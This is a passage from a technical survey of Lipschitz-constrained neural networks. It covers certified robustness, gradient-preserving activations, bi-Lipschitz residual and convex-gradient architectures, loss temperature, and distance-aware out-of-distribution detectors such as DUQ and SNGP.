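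The false certificates described earlier, for 98.42% of the MNIST test images, come from an audit in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025). The paper also presents its own certifier, written in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about its programs. For each pair of classes, the certifier multiplies the norms of all the weight matrices before the last one by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last matrix. The product is an upper bound on how fast the gap between the two classes' scores can change as the input changes.

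This limit is at most √2 times the ordinary product, which the general formula for the certified radius uses. If the two rows are similar, the limit is much smaller and the certified radius is much larger.

A correct formula can give wrong certificates if rounding errors break the constraint. Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt uses reduced precision to maintain its constraint with fewer computing resources, so its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.

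### Why ReLU layers shrink gradients

A ReLU network usually has a slope below 1 even if all the singular values of its weight matrices are exactly 1. Backpropagation computes the gradient by passing a vector backward through the layers. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of this vector, but a ReLU sets the entries for inactive units to zero. If this removes half of the squared length at each layer, the vector shrinks to 1/32 of its original length after ten layers.

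Anil, Lucas and Grosse showed in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) that ReLU networks with norm-constrained weights cannot represent even |x| at full slope. If every weight matrix has norm at most 1 and the network's slope is 1 or −1 at almost every input, then no layer can shorten the backpropagated gradient. At the last hidden layer, this gradient is the row of output weights, which is the same for every input. The ReLUs preserve its length only if every unit with a nonzero output weight is active.

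This must hold for almost every input, so these units never switch off, and removing their ReLUs does not change the function. The last two weight matrices then merge into one, and the same argument applies to the layer before. Repeating it removes every ReLU that affects the output, so the network can only compute a linear function.

The lost slope is easy to calculate for a network with one hidden layer. Suppose hidden unit i has incoming weight wᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ. Where the unit switches on or off, the slope of the output jumps by aᵢ|wᵢ|. If several units switch at zero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum of their jumps to ‖a‖‖w‖, which is at most 1. The slope of |x| jumps by 2, from −1 to 1, so the steepest multiple of |x| the network can represent is |x|/2.

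Anil and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. The version with groups of two is called MaxMin and puts the larger value first. Sorting only rearranges the entries, so the backward vector keeps its length, a property called gradient norm preservation.

GroupSort can represent |x| at full slope. A first layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 maps x to (x, −x)/√2. Sorting turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and an output layer with the same weights gives |x|. Both weight vectors have length 1. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (Tanielian and Biau, 2020) points out that GroupSort can also compute ReLU, because sorting (x, 0) puts ReLU(x) first.

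MaxMin lets a network fold its input space. Anil and colleagues show that, when the weights have limited spectral norm, MaxMin is as expressive as the absolute value. A rotation, an absolute value and another rotation can fold the space along any hyperplane. A fold can bring distant inputs together, as |x| does with x and −x, so gradient norm preservation does not guarantee any minimum sensitivity.

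The same is true of layers that reduce the number of dimensions. The layer that maps (x, y) to x preserves the length of every backward vector, although its output does not depend on y.

### Convolutions and residual layers

A convolutional network preserves gradients only if its convolutions are orthogonal too. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called BCOP to make them so. As Brau and colleagues summarise it, BCOP builds a k-by-k convolution from 2k − 1 orthogonal matrices. It makes each matrix orthogonal by repeatedly replacing every singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

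Orthogonal convolutions do not form a single connected set. Training changes the weights gradually, so a network that starts in one connected part of the set cannot reach another. Li and colleagues show that doubling the number of channels solves this problem for BCOP convolutions, because the largest connected part with 2n channels can reproduce every BCOP convolution with n channels.

ReLU can also reach full slope if the layers are residual. With one input, W = 1 and b = 0, the convex potential layer (CPL) described earlier computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The argument against ReLU does not apply here because the residual connection gives the signal a path around the activation.

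Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) prove in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs. For d inputs, layers of width d + 3 are enough if the network can be as deep as necessary.

Anil and colleagues had already proved a similar theorem for GroupSort networks, but with a different measure of vector size. Brau and colleagues caution that this theorem does not carry over directly to the Euclidean distances used for certified radii. To their knowledge, no one has settled the general case of functions with several outputs.

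These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In Kuang and colleagues' autoencoder experiment, CPL, SLL and MaxMin all finished within 1% of PCA's error. The cosine–sine network did much better under the same type of constraint, so the bound of 1 does not by itself explain why the other three did no better. The experiment does not show whether those three designs were unable to represent a better autoencoder or whether training failed to find one.

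### How the loss determines the slope

Training does not push a network toward the maximum slope of 1 unless a steeper slope lowers the training loss. Suppose the training points are −1 with label −1 and 1 with label +1, and the classifier predicts the sign of f(x) = sx, where s is between 0 and 1. Since f is 1-Lipschitz, |f(x)| is a certified radius at x. When s = 1, both points have a certified radius of 1, which is their exact distance from the decision boundary. When s = 0.1, the boundary is in the same place but the certified radius is only 0.1.

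The hinge loss is max(0, m − y f(x)), where y is the label and m is a chosen margin. If m is 0.1, the loss reaches zero at a slope of 0.1, and further training cannot reduce it. If m is 1, the slope must reach 1 before the loss is zero.

Béthune and colleagues describe a similar effect with cross-entropy, the most common classification loss, which for two classes is log(1 + exp(−τ y f(x))). They call τ the temperature and multiply the score by it, whereas Brau and colleagues divide by the temperature, so "high" and "low" have opposite meanings in the two papers. With τ = 1, raising the slope from 0.1 to 1 lowers the loss at each point from 0.64 to 0.31. With τ = 100, the loss is already about 0.00005 at a slope of 0.1, so training can barely lower it further by raising the slope.

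A low τ therefore encourages the network to use more of the slope it is permitted, but it can reduce accuracy. When τ is very small, the loss is approximately log 2 − τ y f(x)/2, so minimising it maximises the average of y f(x), and correctly classified points count as much as misclassified ones.

Suppose 60% of the negative class lies at 0 and 40% at 2, while the positive class is split evenly between 1 and 3. A zigzag function that scores these four places −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, in order from 0 to 3, is 1-Lipschitz and classifies every point correctly. Its average score is 1 higher for the positive class than for the negative class. The line x − 0.5 misclassifies the points at 2, but its average score is 1.2 higher for the positive class. If the classes are equally common, a very low τ favours the line. Béthune and colleagues prove that the error of classifiers favoured in this way can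 come arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the classes do not overlap.

With a higher τ, misclassified points dominate the loss. Training accuracy improves, but the network needs more data to avoid overfitting. Multiplying τ by ten has the same effect as multiplying the Lipschitz bound by ten. Training can have the same effect on an unconstrained network by increasing its scores, and Béthune and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of such a network must grow without limit as the cross-entropy approaches zero.

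Béthune and colleagues think the default of τ = 1 is partly why people believe 1-Lipschitz networks are inaccurate. With tuned loss settings, a small 1-Lipschitz network with 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with randomly assigned labels, so the constraint does not prevent a network from learning very complicated boundaries. But tuning did not remove the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, the settings that gave the highest ordinary accuracy gave lower robust accuracy, and vice versa.

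Other losses control this trade-off more directly:

- The HKR loss, −y f(x) + α max(0, m − y f(x)), adds a hinge term to the average that a very low τ would maximise. A larger α gives more weight to the points that have not reached the margin.
- GloRo adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 Lε, where ε is the desired radius. The network certifies an input at that radius exactly when the extra class does not win.
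- BRONet's loss reduces the influence of inputs whose margins are already comfortably large, so that training can concentrate on the rest.

### Scores that equal the distance to the boundary

For a given decision boundary, the best 1-Lipschitz score is the signed distance function. Its size is the distance from the input to the nearest point with the other label, and its sign gives the predicted class. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that this function is 1-Lipschitz. If x and x′ have the same label, let z be the nearest point to x′ with the other label. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to z is at most ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − z‖, so the score of x exceeds that of x′ in size by at most ‖x − x′‖. The same holds with the two points exchanged. If x and x′ have different labels, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at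 most ‖x − x′‖.

No 1-Lipschitz score can be larger in magnitude than the signed distance function with the same boundary, because the score is zero at the boundary and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. For the signed distance function, the certified radius is exactly the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Béthune and colleagues point out that an attacker can find this example in one step by following the gradient, but they suggest that this may make the classifier easier to interpret. The signed distance function of the most accurate possible classifier gives the largest certificates available without losing accuracy, but no one can construct it for a real task because the ideal boundary is unknown.

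A network can still learn a signed distance function for its own boundary. In 2023, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues proposed unitary-gradient networks, classifiers designed to have a gradient of length 1. Brau and colleagues later explained in a tutorial that if the difference between two class scores is smooth and its gradient has length exactly 1 in a region around the boundary, then it equals the signed distance near the boundary.

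Farther from the decision boundary, the score may decrease as the distance grows. Suppose f(x) = x for x up to 1, and beyond that f zigzags between 1 and 0.5 with slopes of −1 and 1. The slope of f is 1 or −1 wherever it is defined, and the only decision boundary is at 0. An input at x = 100 is 100 away from the boundary, but its certified radius is at most 1.

Signed distance can also measure how far an input lies from the training data, as in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023).

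### Constraints near the data or everywhere

Layer constraints apply to every possible input, including all the pixel combinations that look like random noise. Rosca and colleagues argue that this restricts the network needlessly in places where there is no data. The alternative is a gradient penalty, which adds to the loss a term such as

λ · average of (‖∇f(x)‖² − K²)²,

where K is the target slope and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average covers training inputs or points near them, so the penalty has little direct effect elsewhere.

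They compared spectral normalisation with a gradient penalty on the interlocking crescents described earlier. The four-layer network had fitted the points poorly under spectral normalisation with a bound of 1, but it separated them well with a gradient penalty. They then searched many small neighbourhoods for the steepest slope. The penalty limited slopes most strongly around the training data, while spectral normalisation limited them everywhere. The penalty also constrained the norms of the individual layers much less.

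This comparison doesn't show that constraining the whole space was the problem, because the two methods also differ in whether they act on the network as a whole, as the penalty does, or on each layer, as spectral normalisation does. The loss probably played a part too. In a ReLU network with unrestricted biases, the boundary that fitted well at a bound of 10 was already available at a bound of 1, so raising τ to 10 should have helped in the same way as raising the bound.

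In regression, a Lipschitz bound that is too low prevents a good fit. No network with a Lipschitz constant below 50 can match y = 50x, whatever its architecture or training loss. The effect on classification is less direct, but Rosca and colleagues cite work on robust training in which accuracy fell sharply once the Lipschitz constant became too low.

A gradient penalty cannot replace a global bound when the goal is a certificate, because it only discourages steep slopes at the points it samples, and the network may be steeper between them. In principle, a certificate needs a Lipschitz bound only within the certified radius around the input. Kuang and colleagues note that methods for computing such local bounds exist, but those that track the range of each neuron become uninformative over large regions.

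The effect of a constraint also depends on the rest of the training set-up. Rosca and colleagues trained two unconstrained MNIST classifiers with different learning rates. The classifiers had the same test accuracy, but one was more sensitive to changes in its input. A Lipschitz bound that severely restricts that classifier could therefore have little effect on the other.

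## Networks with a guaranteed minimum sensitivity

A positive lower Lipschitz bound rules out the folds that gradient norm preservation allows. It is harder to build in than an upper bound, because adding functions preserves the existence of an upper bound but can destroy a positive lower bound, although composition preserves both. For example, the functions x and −x each preserve every distance, but their sum is 0 everywhere. Neural networks use sums throughout, so a design that guarantees a positive lower bound needs some rule that stops the terms of a sum from cancelling.

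### Residual blocks with a small correction

A residual block, f(x) = x + g(x), also has a lower bound if the Lipschitz constant c of g is below 1. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their corrections g(x) and g(x′) differ by at most cd, which is too little to cancel the original difference. The triangle inequality then gives

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖.

Behrmann and colleagues built the invertible residual network, or i-ResNet, from such blocks in 2019. One way to keep c below 1 is to spectrally normalise the layers inside g. SNGP, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, relies on the same inequality.

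The block has an inverse, but there is usually no formula for it. To recover x from y = x + g(x), one can start with any guess z and repeatedly replace it with y − g(z). Each round multiplies the error by at most c. With c = 0.5, ten rounds shrink the error about a thousandfold, while with c = 0.9 the same reduction can take 66 rounds.

The guarantee weakens as a network stacks more blocks, because both bounds multiply. A block with c = 0.5 multiplies distances by between 0.5 and 1.5. Ten of them multiply distances by between 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, and 1.5¹⁰, about 58, so the limit on distortion, the ratio of the two bounds, is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The earlier guarantee for nearest-neighbour detectors would then require unfamiliar inputs to lie 59,000 times as far from the training examples as familiar ones do. Two 32-by-32 colour images are never more than about 55 apart, so every familiar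 image would have to lie within 0.001 of a training image, which is about a quarter of one brightness step in a single colour value.

The true distortion may be far smaller. A block that computes 1.5x followed by one that computes 0.5x gives 0.75x, which has a distortion of 1, but the product of the bounds only guarantees that it is at most 9. Products of upper bounds are loose in the same way, but here both the lower and upper bounds are affected.

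A smaller c keeps the guarantee useful, but each block can then change its input only slightly. With c = 0.05, ten blocks scale distances by a factor between 0.60 and 1.63, a distortion of 2.7.

*Semantic Latent Alignment for Flow Matching with Invertible Bi-Lipschitz Adapters* (Nützel, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) fixes the total distortion in advance. Its network rearranges the codes that an image autoencoder produces so that images with similar content get similar codes, and the network's inverse restores the original codes before decoding. Each block multiplies its input by cosh λ, then adds a correction with Lipschitz constant at most tanh λ. The block's stretching bounds are cosh λ ± sinh λ, which equal e^λ and e^−λ, so the λ values of successive blocks add up. A total of 0.5 allows stretching by a factor between 0.607 and 1.649. The rescaling centres the bounds on 1 but doesn't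 lower the distortion. Ten rescaled blocks with c = 0.5 would have bounds of 1/243 and 243, whose ratio is again about 59,000.

Nützel and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 based on the data. A map with bounds e^−λ and e^λ can change the ratio between two distances by at most a factor of e^(2λ). They compared the ratios in the original codes with those in a separate image model that supplied the desired similarities. Their choice of λ allowed the necessary change for 99.3% of the sampled triples of images in one medical dataset and 98.5% in another. Staying within this limit is necessary for each triple, but it doesn't prove that one network can satisfy them all at once.

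In control experiments, networks that were invertible but had no such bounds were nearly rank-deficient, because their outputs varied along very few directions. Their largest singular values exceeded 360. The map from (a, b) to (a, b + 100a) shows how an invertible map can be nearly rank-deficient. Its inverse subtracts 100a from the second coordinate, but its singular values are about 100 and 0.01, so its distortion is about 10,000.

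### Maps that residual blocks miss

A single residual block cannot compute −x, because g(x) would have to be −2x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Adding more blocks doesn't help in one dimension, because each block has a slope of at least 1 − c and is therefore increasing, and any chain of increasing functions is also increasing. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi cite this limit as a weakness of i-ResNets.

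Depth does help with two inputs, because the map from x to −x is a half-turn of the plane, which four 45° turns can produce. Each turn uses one block, whose correction needs a Lipschitz constant of only 2 sin 22.5°, or about 0.77. The guaranteed upper bound on the distortion of the four blocks together is about 3,200, even though a half-turn preserves every distance.

No number of residual blocks can produce a reflection, such as the map from (x, y) to (−x, y). A reflection's Jacobian has a negative determinant, but the determinant for a residual block is always positive. If g were gradually shrunk to zero, the determinant would end at 1, and it could not pass through zero on the way because the lower bound on sensitivity stays positive. Stacking blocks multiplies their determinants, so the determinant for the whole stack is also positive.

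### A network built from a convex function

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi avoid multiplying bounds by constraining the whole network at once. They use the gradient of a convex function, which is a function whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. A function is μ-strongly convex if it remains convex after one subtracts μ‖x‖²/2. Its gradient then changes by at least μ times the distance between two inputs, so strong convexity gives the gradient a lower Lipschitz bound. A curvature bound on the same function gives the gradient an upper one. To get both, the network computes its output in four steps:

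1. An input-convex network G turns a vector y into a single number. Each layer applies a convex, non-decreasing activation such as ReLU to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and y itself. The weights on the previous layer cannot be negative, which keeps the result convex in y.
2. Adding ‖y‖²/(2β) to G gives a function F that is 1/β-strongly convex.
3. For an input x, an optimiser finds the vector y*(x) that maximises ⟨y, x⟩ − F(y). The maximum value, as a function of x, is the Legendre–Fenchel transform of F, and y*(x) is the gradient of that transform.
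4. The output is f(x) = y*(x) + αx.

At the maximum, the gradient of F equals x, so step 3 inverts the gradient of F. That gradient stretches distances by a factor of at least 1/β, so its inverse stretches them by at most β. The Legendre–Fenchel transform is also convex, so a change in x never moves y*(x) in an opposing direction, and the changes in αx and y*(x) cannot cancel when the two are added. f therefore stretches distances by a factor of at least α and at most α + β, however many layers G has.

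In a one-input example with α = 1, β = 3 and G(y) = |y|, the optimiser maximises xy − |y| − y²/6 over y. The best y is 0 for x between −1 and 1, and 3(x − 1) for x above 1. So f has a slope of 1 in the middle and 4 outside, which are exactly its lower and upper bounds. With α = 0, f would be flat in the middle, and the network would map every input there to the same output.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi prove that the design can approximate every function that satisfies its two bounds and is the gradient of a convex function. A single network of this type cannot compute any other function. Because the Jacobian of a gradient is symmetric, the network cannot compute a quarter-turn of the plane or the shear from (x, y) to (x + 2y, y). It also cannot compute −x in any number of dimensions. Stacking several such networks makes more functions possible, but the bounds then multiply again.

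### Inexact optimisation and running cost

The bounds assume that step 3 finds the exact maximum, but a real optimiser stops after a finite number of steps. For gradient descent with a suitable step size, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi prove an upper bound that holds after any number of steps and approaches the intended value. They could not prove a matching lower bound.

A weaker bound holds for inputs that are not too close together. If the optimiser's error is at most ε at each of two inputs a distance δ apart, the lower bound falls from α to α − 2ε/δ at worst. With α = 1 and ε = 0.001, this gives 0.98 for inputs 0.1 apart, but no guarantee for inputs 0.001 apart. Detectors mainly need to separate inputs that are much farther apart, so the weaker bound should matter little for them.

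The choice of optimiser also matters. In a two-dimensional test, gradient descent and Newton's method brought both measured constants close to their intended values, but the popular optimisers Adam and RMSprop did not, and the lower constant was furthest off.

Training takes about ten times as much computation per iteration as it does for an ordinary feedforward network of similar size. That figure already includes the savings from computing the gradient with the first and second derivatives of F at the final y*, rather than backpropagating through every step of the optimiser. This cuts computation roughly tenfold and memory a hundredfold. Starting each search from the solution found in the previous pass over the data saves further steps. A variant that needs less computation imposes the bounds only on selected inputs, which leaves the network free to ignore the others.

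A high floor can also make training fail. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi used their network in a classifier that compares an input's features with the average for each class, and trained it on two interlocking crescents of points. Accuracy was 99.1% with α = β = 1 but 50.3%, no better than guessing, with α = β = 5. Both settings allow the same distortion, and rescaling the features turns the networks of one setting into those of the other, so the higher floor did not make the task impossible. The larger scale probably made the classifier too hard to train.

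### How closely networks approach the upper bound

To test how tight the bound L is, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi trained small networks to fit a function that equals x below zero and x + 1 above it. The target jumps at zero, so a network should become as steep there as L permits. The table gives the steepest measured slope as a percentage of L, averaged over five runs.

| Network | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 50 |
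|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 80.1% | 68.9% | 32.5% |
| Orthogonal layers | 75.1% | 48.9% | 14.6% |
| SLL | 77.6% | 50.0% | 15.7% |
| LMN (a residual design with GroupSort) | 100.0% | 98.5% | 26.0% |
| BiLipNet, monotone layers only | 98.0% | 58.9% | 6.8% |
| Kinoshita and Toyoizumi | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The new network was the only one whose measured slope came close to the limit L at every setting. Loose bounds may not fully explain why the others fell short. BiLipNet's measured slope was about 4.9 at L = 5 and 5.9 at L = 10 but only 3.4 at L = 50, which suggests a training problem as well. In another test, with the target y = x and a limit of 1,000, several of the competing designs learned functions that wobbled around the line or trained more slowly, while the new network fitted it closely. The competing designs multiply their input by L, which may create many poor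 solutions where training can get stuck.

The step experiment had one input and one output, and it measured only the upper bound. A separate test checked both bounds in 100 untrained networks with two inputs, a lower bound of 4 and an upper bound of 64. The measured upper constants clustered at 64, while the lower ones were more spread out. Neither test shows how close a large trained network would come to the maximum permitted distortion.

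### BiLipNet and systems with memory

In *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* (2024), Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester introduced BiLipNet, which alternates strongly monotone layers with orthogonal ones. A function is strongly monotone with constant μ if

⟨f(x) − f(x′), x − x′⟩ ≥ μ‖x − x′‖² for every pair of inputs.

This condition means that when the input moves, the output moves at least μ times as far in the same direction, though it may also move in other directions. This gives a lower Lipschitz bound of μ. A residual block satisfies the condition with μ = 1 − c, and Kinoshita and Toyoizumi's network satisfies it with μ = α.

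Strong monotonicity also prevents these designs from representing some maps. When the input moves, the output must move in a direction less than 90° away from the input's, which excludes −x and the quarter-turn. Orthogonal layers supply the missing rotations and add no distortion, because they preserve every distance. Whether they also supply reflections depends on how the designer computes the weights. The matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, described earlier, produces only rotations.

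The bounds of the monotone layers still multiply. If a total distortion of 10 is split equally across five layers, each layer's distortion is 10^(1/5), or about 1.58. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi add that no theorem establishes which functions BiLipNet can approximate. In the step experiment, they omitted its orthogonal layers to avoid the loose bounds that come from stacking many layers, so the table above does not describe the full design.

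BiLipNet's certificate for each layer is tighter than the simple residual bound, but Nützel and colleagues chose the simple bound. Their network uses convolutions and must compute an inverse for every generated image, which the simple residual form makes easy. They needed the bound only to limit distortion, so it didn't matter if the network stayed well within it.

A guaranteed minimum sensitivity also helps with optimisation. Zhang, Wang and Manchester (2026), in *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN*, recall that if g is bi-Lipschitz with equal input and output dimensions, J(u) = ‖g(u)‖² is easy to minimise. Its gradient has length at least 2m‖g(u)‖, where m is the lower bound of g, so the gradient vanishes only at the minimum and gradient descent with a suitable step size cannot get stuck elsewhere. This makes J a useful substitute for a loss that is hard to evaluate.

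Zhang and colleagues extend BiLipNet to systems with memory, which turn a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. For these systems, a lower bound no longer guarantees an inverse. For example, a system that outputs 0 and then repeats its input one step late preserves distances between whole sequences exactly, so both bounds are 1, but it can never produce a sequence that starts with any value other than 0. Recovering its latest input also requires waiting for the next output. Neither problem arises with ordinary vectors, because a bi-Lipschitz map between spaces of equal dimension always has an inverse.

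The BiLipREN network has an inverse that works in real time and tolerates errors. If the inverse reconstructs the inputs from slightly wrong outputs and a slightly wrong starting internal state, the reconstruction error stays below a fixed multiple of those two errors, and the effect of the wrong starting state decays exponentially. BiLipREN combines strongly monotone layers that have memory with orthogonal layers, and its inverse is another BiLipREN.

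### Fewer features than inputs

An extractor with fewer features than pixel values cannot have a positive lower bound on its sensitivity over the whole input space. This follows from the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which Karol Borsuk proved in 1933. By this theorem, any continuous map from a sphere in k + 1 dimensions to k numbers gives the same value to some pair of opposite points.

The proof is short for two inputs and one feature. For a point p on a circle in the input plane, let D(p) be the feature at p minus the feature at the opposite point. Moving p halfway round the circle swaps the two points and turns D into −D. Since D changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere along the way, where p and its opposite point have the same feature.

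The circle can have any radius, so two inputs can have identical features however far apart they are. Restricting the inputs to valid images does not remove the problem. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the set of all 32-by-32 colour images contains a sphere of diameter 1 in 3,072 dimensions. An extractor with 512 features must therefore give identical features to at least one pair of valid images that are exactly 1 apart. The theorem guarantees only that such a pair exists, and both images could look like random noise.

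When the input and output dimensions differ, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi join two of their networks with a matrix that adds zeros or drops coordinates. Adding zeros preserves both the upper and lower bounds on sensitivity, but dropping coordinates preserves only the upper bound. For an experiment on 28-by-28 images of clothing, they reduced 784 dimensions to 50 and set α to 0. This network had no guaranteed minimum sensitivity, only a guaranteed maximum.

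The alternative is to keep every dimension. *VINA* (Shekhar, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes invertible networks that estimate the causes of a measurement. If 10 unknown quantities produce 2 measured ones, the network outputs the 2 measurements and 8 more numbers that hold the remaining information. A detector could likewise use all 10 outputs, but if it used only the 2 measurements, it would again lose the guaranteed minimum sensitivity.

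Keeping the number of dimensions equal can also leave classes that no linear boundary separates. Suppose one class fills a disc and the other forms a ring around it. A continuous, invertible map of the plane can bend both shapes, but the image of the ring still surrounds the image of the disc, so no straight line can separate them. Adding a third dimension solves this, since the map from (x, y) to (x, y, x² + y²) lifts the ring above the disc. However, Shekhar and colleagues found that padding their networks with extra dimensions improved the results only up to a point, after which adding more made them worse.

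### Lower bounds on the data alone

The theorem concerns entire spheres, but real data may occupy only a thin part of the input space. If all inputs lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, the map from (x, y) to x preserves every distance between them. More generally, by a version of Whitney's embedding theorem, almost every linear projection to 2k + 1 dimensions keeps the distances between points on a smooth, closed and bounded k-dimensional surface to at least a fixed positive fraction of their original values. For a ten-dimensional surface of images, 21 features would be enough in principle, although Whitney's theorem does not give the size of that fraction.

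Such a lower bound, m, applies only on the surface, so it does not cover unfamiliar inputs that lie off it. If the extractor also has an upper bound L everywhere, unfamiliar inputs close to the surface are still guaranteed some separation from familiar ones. If an unfamiliar input is at distance e from the surface and d from a familiar input, the features of the two inputs are at least md − (m + L)e apart. With m = 0.5, L = 1 and d = 10, this minimum is 3.5 when e is 1, but when e is 4 the expression is negative and there is no guarantee.

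A decoder lets us check individual inputs without knowing the surface. Suppose a decoder with a Lipschitz bound of 2 reconstructs each of two images from its features with an error of at most 0.5. If the images are 10 apart, their reconstructions are at least 9 apart, so their features must be at least 4.5 apart. The argument also holds for unfamiliar images if the decoder reconstructs them well. If two images 10 apart had identical features, their reconstructions would also be identical, and at least one of the errors would be 5 or more.

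## Sensitive features for out-of-distribution detection

Feature-based detectors fail when feature collapse gives an unfamiliar input the features of a familiar one. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, argue that the usual training loss encourages this. Training pushes the loss towards zero by making the features very sensitive to changes along the few directions that separate the classes, while changes in other directions barely affect them. A house number may differ from a truck mainly in those other directions, so the two can end up with similar features.

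A lower Lipschitz bound prevents this, but a detector also needs an upper bound. If a network multiplies every distance by 1,000, faint camera noise can move a familiar image's features as far as a change of subject would.

The upper bound also certifies the detector's decisions against small perturbations. Suppose the score s(x) has Lipschitz bound L and the detector flags inputs that score above a threshold t. A perturbation δ changes the score by at most L‖δ‖. A flagged input therefore stays flagged under every perturbation shorter than (s(x) − t)/L, and an accepted input stays accepted under every perturbation shorter than (t − s(x))/L. With t = 5 and L = 1, an attacker needs a perturbation of length at least 2 to get an unfamiliar image of a house number that scores 7 accepted, and at least 1 to get a familiar image of a truck that scores 4 flagged. With L = 100, lengths of 0.02 and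 0.01 could be enough.

Three methods from 2020 and 2021, DUQ, SNGP and DDU, were designed to get both properties from a single network. The strongest detectors at the time were deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks and so need several times as much computation as a single network.

### Class centroids and a gradient penalty

DUQ, short for deterministic uncertainty quantification, is the method that van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020. It replaces the softmax layer with distances. Each class c has a centroid e_c, which is a vector of n numbers, and a weight matrix W_c. If f(x) is the feature vector, the score for class c is

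K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)).

The score is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the length scale σ. On images, van Amersfoort and colleagues used σ = 0.1. If the entries of W_c f(x) typically differ from those of the centroid by 0.1, the score is 0.61. For a difference of 0.2 it is 0.14, and for 0.3 it is 0.01.

The network predicts the class with the highest score and uses that score as its confidence. Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, so with K classes the highest is always at least 1/K. DUQ's scores have no such constraint and can all be close to 0, which indicates that the input fits none of the classes.

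For each batch of training images, the loss pushes the score of the correct class towards 1 and the other scores towards 0. Each centroid then moves towards the current average of W_c f(x) for its class, keeping 99% to 99.9% of its old value. Earlier networks of this type were hard to train because their centroids were unstable.

Nothing in this loss controls where unfamiliar inputs go, so van Amersfoort and colleagues added the penalty

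λ (‖∇ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²,

where the gradient is with respect to the input. It is two-sided, because it discourages slopes below 1 as well as above. A one-sided version, λ max(0, ‖∇ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1), only discourages steep slopes.

They compared the versions on two interlocking crescents of points. With the two-sided penalty, the network was confident only near the data. With the one-sided penalty, or none, it was also confident in patches well outside the data. This supports the idea that an upper limit alone is not enough, but they didn't repeat the one-sided test on images.

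They called their explanation speculative because, as mentioned earlier, the penalty has no effect in directions at right angles to the gradient. The sum of the scores is a single number, so it has one gradient at each input. For a 32-by-32 colour image, the penalty therefore leaves 3,071 of the 3,072 independent directions unconstrained.

The penalty also fails to measure the features' sensitivity at a centroid, where K_c has its maximum and its gradient is zero however strongly the features respond to the input. The classification loss pulls training images towards the centroid, so it conflicts with the penalty, which requires a nonzero gradient. Penalising the features directly would avoid this conflict. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried this with a random estimate of the Jacobian's size that takes little compute, but it worked only on the crescents and gave poor results on larger datasets.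 They also tried invertible feature extractors, which worked on the crescents but did not give both good accuracy and good uncertainty on images.

In the image experiments, a DUQ model trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, separated these from MNIST's handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.955. A softmax network with the same architecture scored 0.843, and an ensemble of five networks scored 0.861. Most of this gain came from the distance-based output, since DUQ scored 0.948 even without the penalty. Raising the penalty weight λ to 1 lowered the AUROC to 0.934, which is worse than using no penalty.

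The penalty had a larger effect when the training set was CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar images were house numbers from SVHN. With λ = 0.5, it raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax network scored 0.906 and an ensemble of five scored 0.933. There is no one-sided comparison on these images, so the improvement could have come from limiting steep slopes, discouraging flat ones, or both.

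Computing the penalty also raised the training time per pass over the data from 27 to 103 seconds, about the same as for an ensemble of five softmax networks. Once trained, DUQ ran about four times as fast as the ensemble.

### Spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process

Liu and colleagues introduced SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) in 2020 and extended it in the 2022 paper. SNGP replaces the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation and the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes predictions based on an input's similarity to the training examples.

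They motivate the design with a worst-case argument. Suppose nature may choose the labels of unfamiliar inputs so as to hurt the model as much as possible. If π is the probability that an input is familiar and there are K classes, the best prediction is

π · (the model's prediction) + (1 − π) · (a probability of 1/K for every class).

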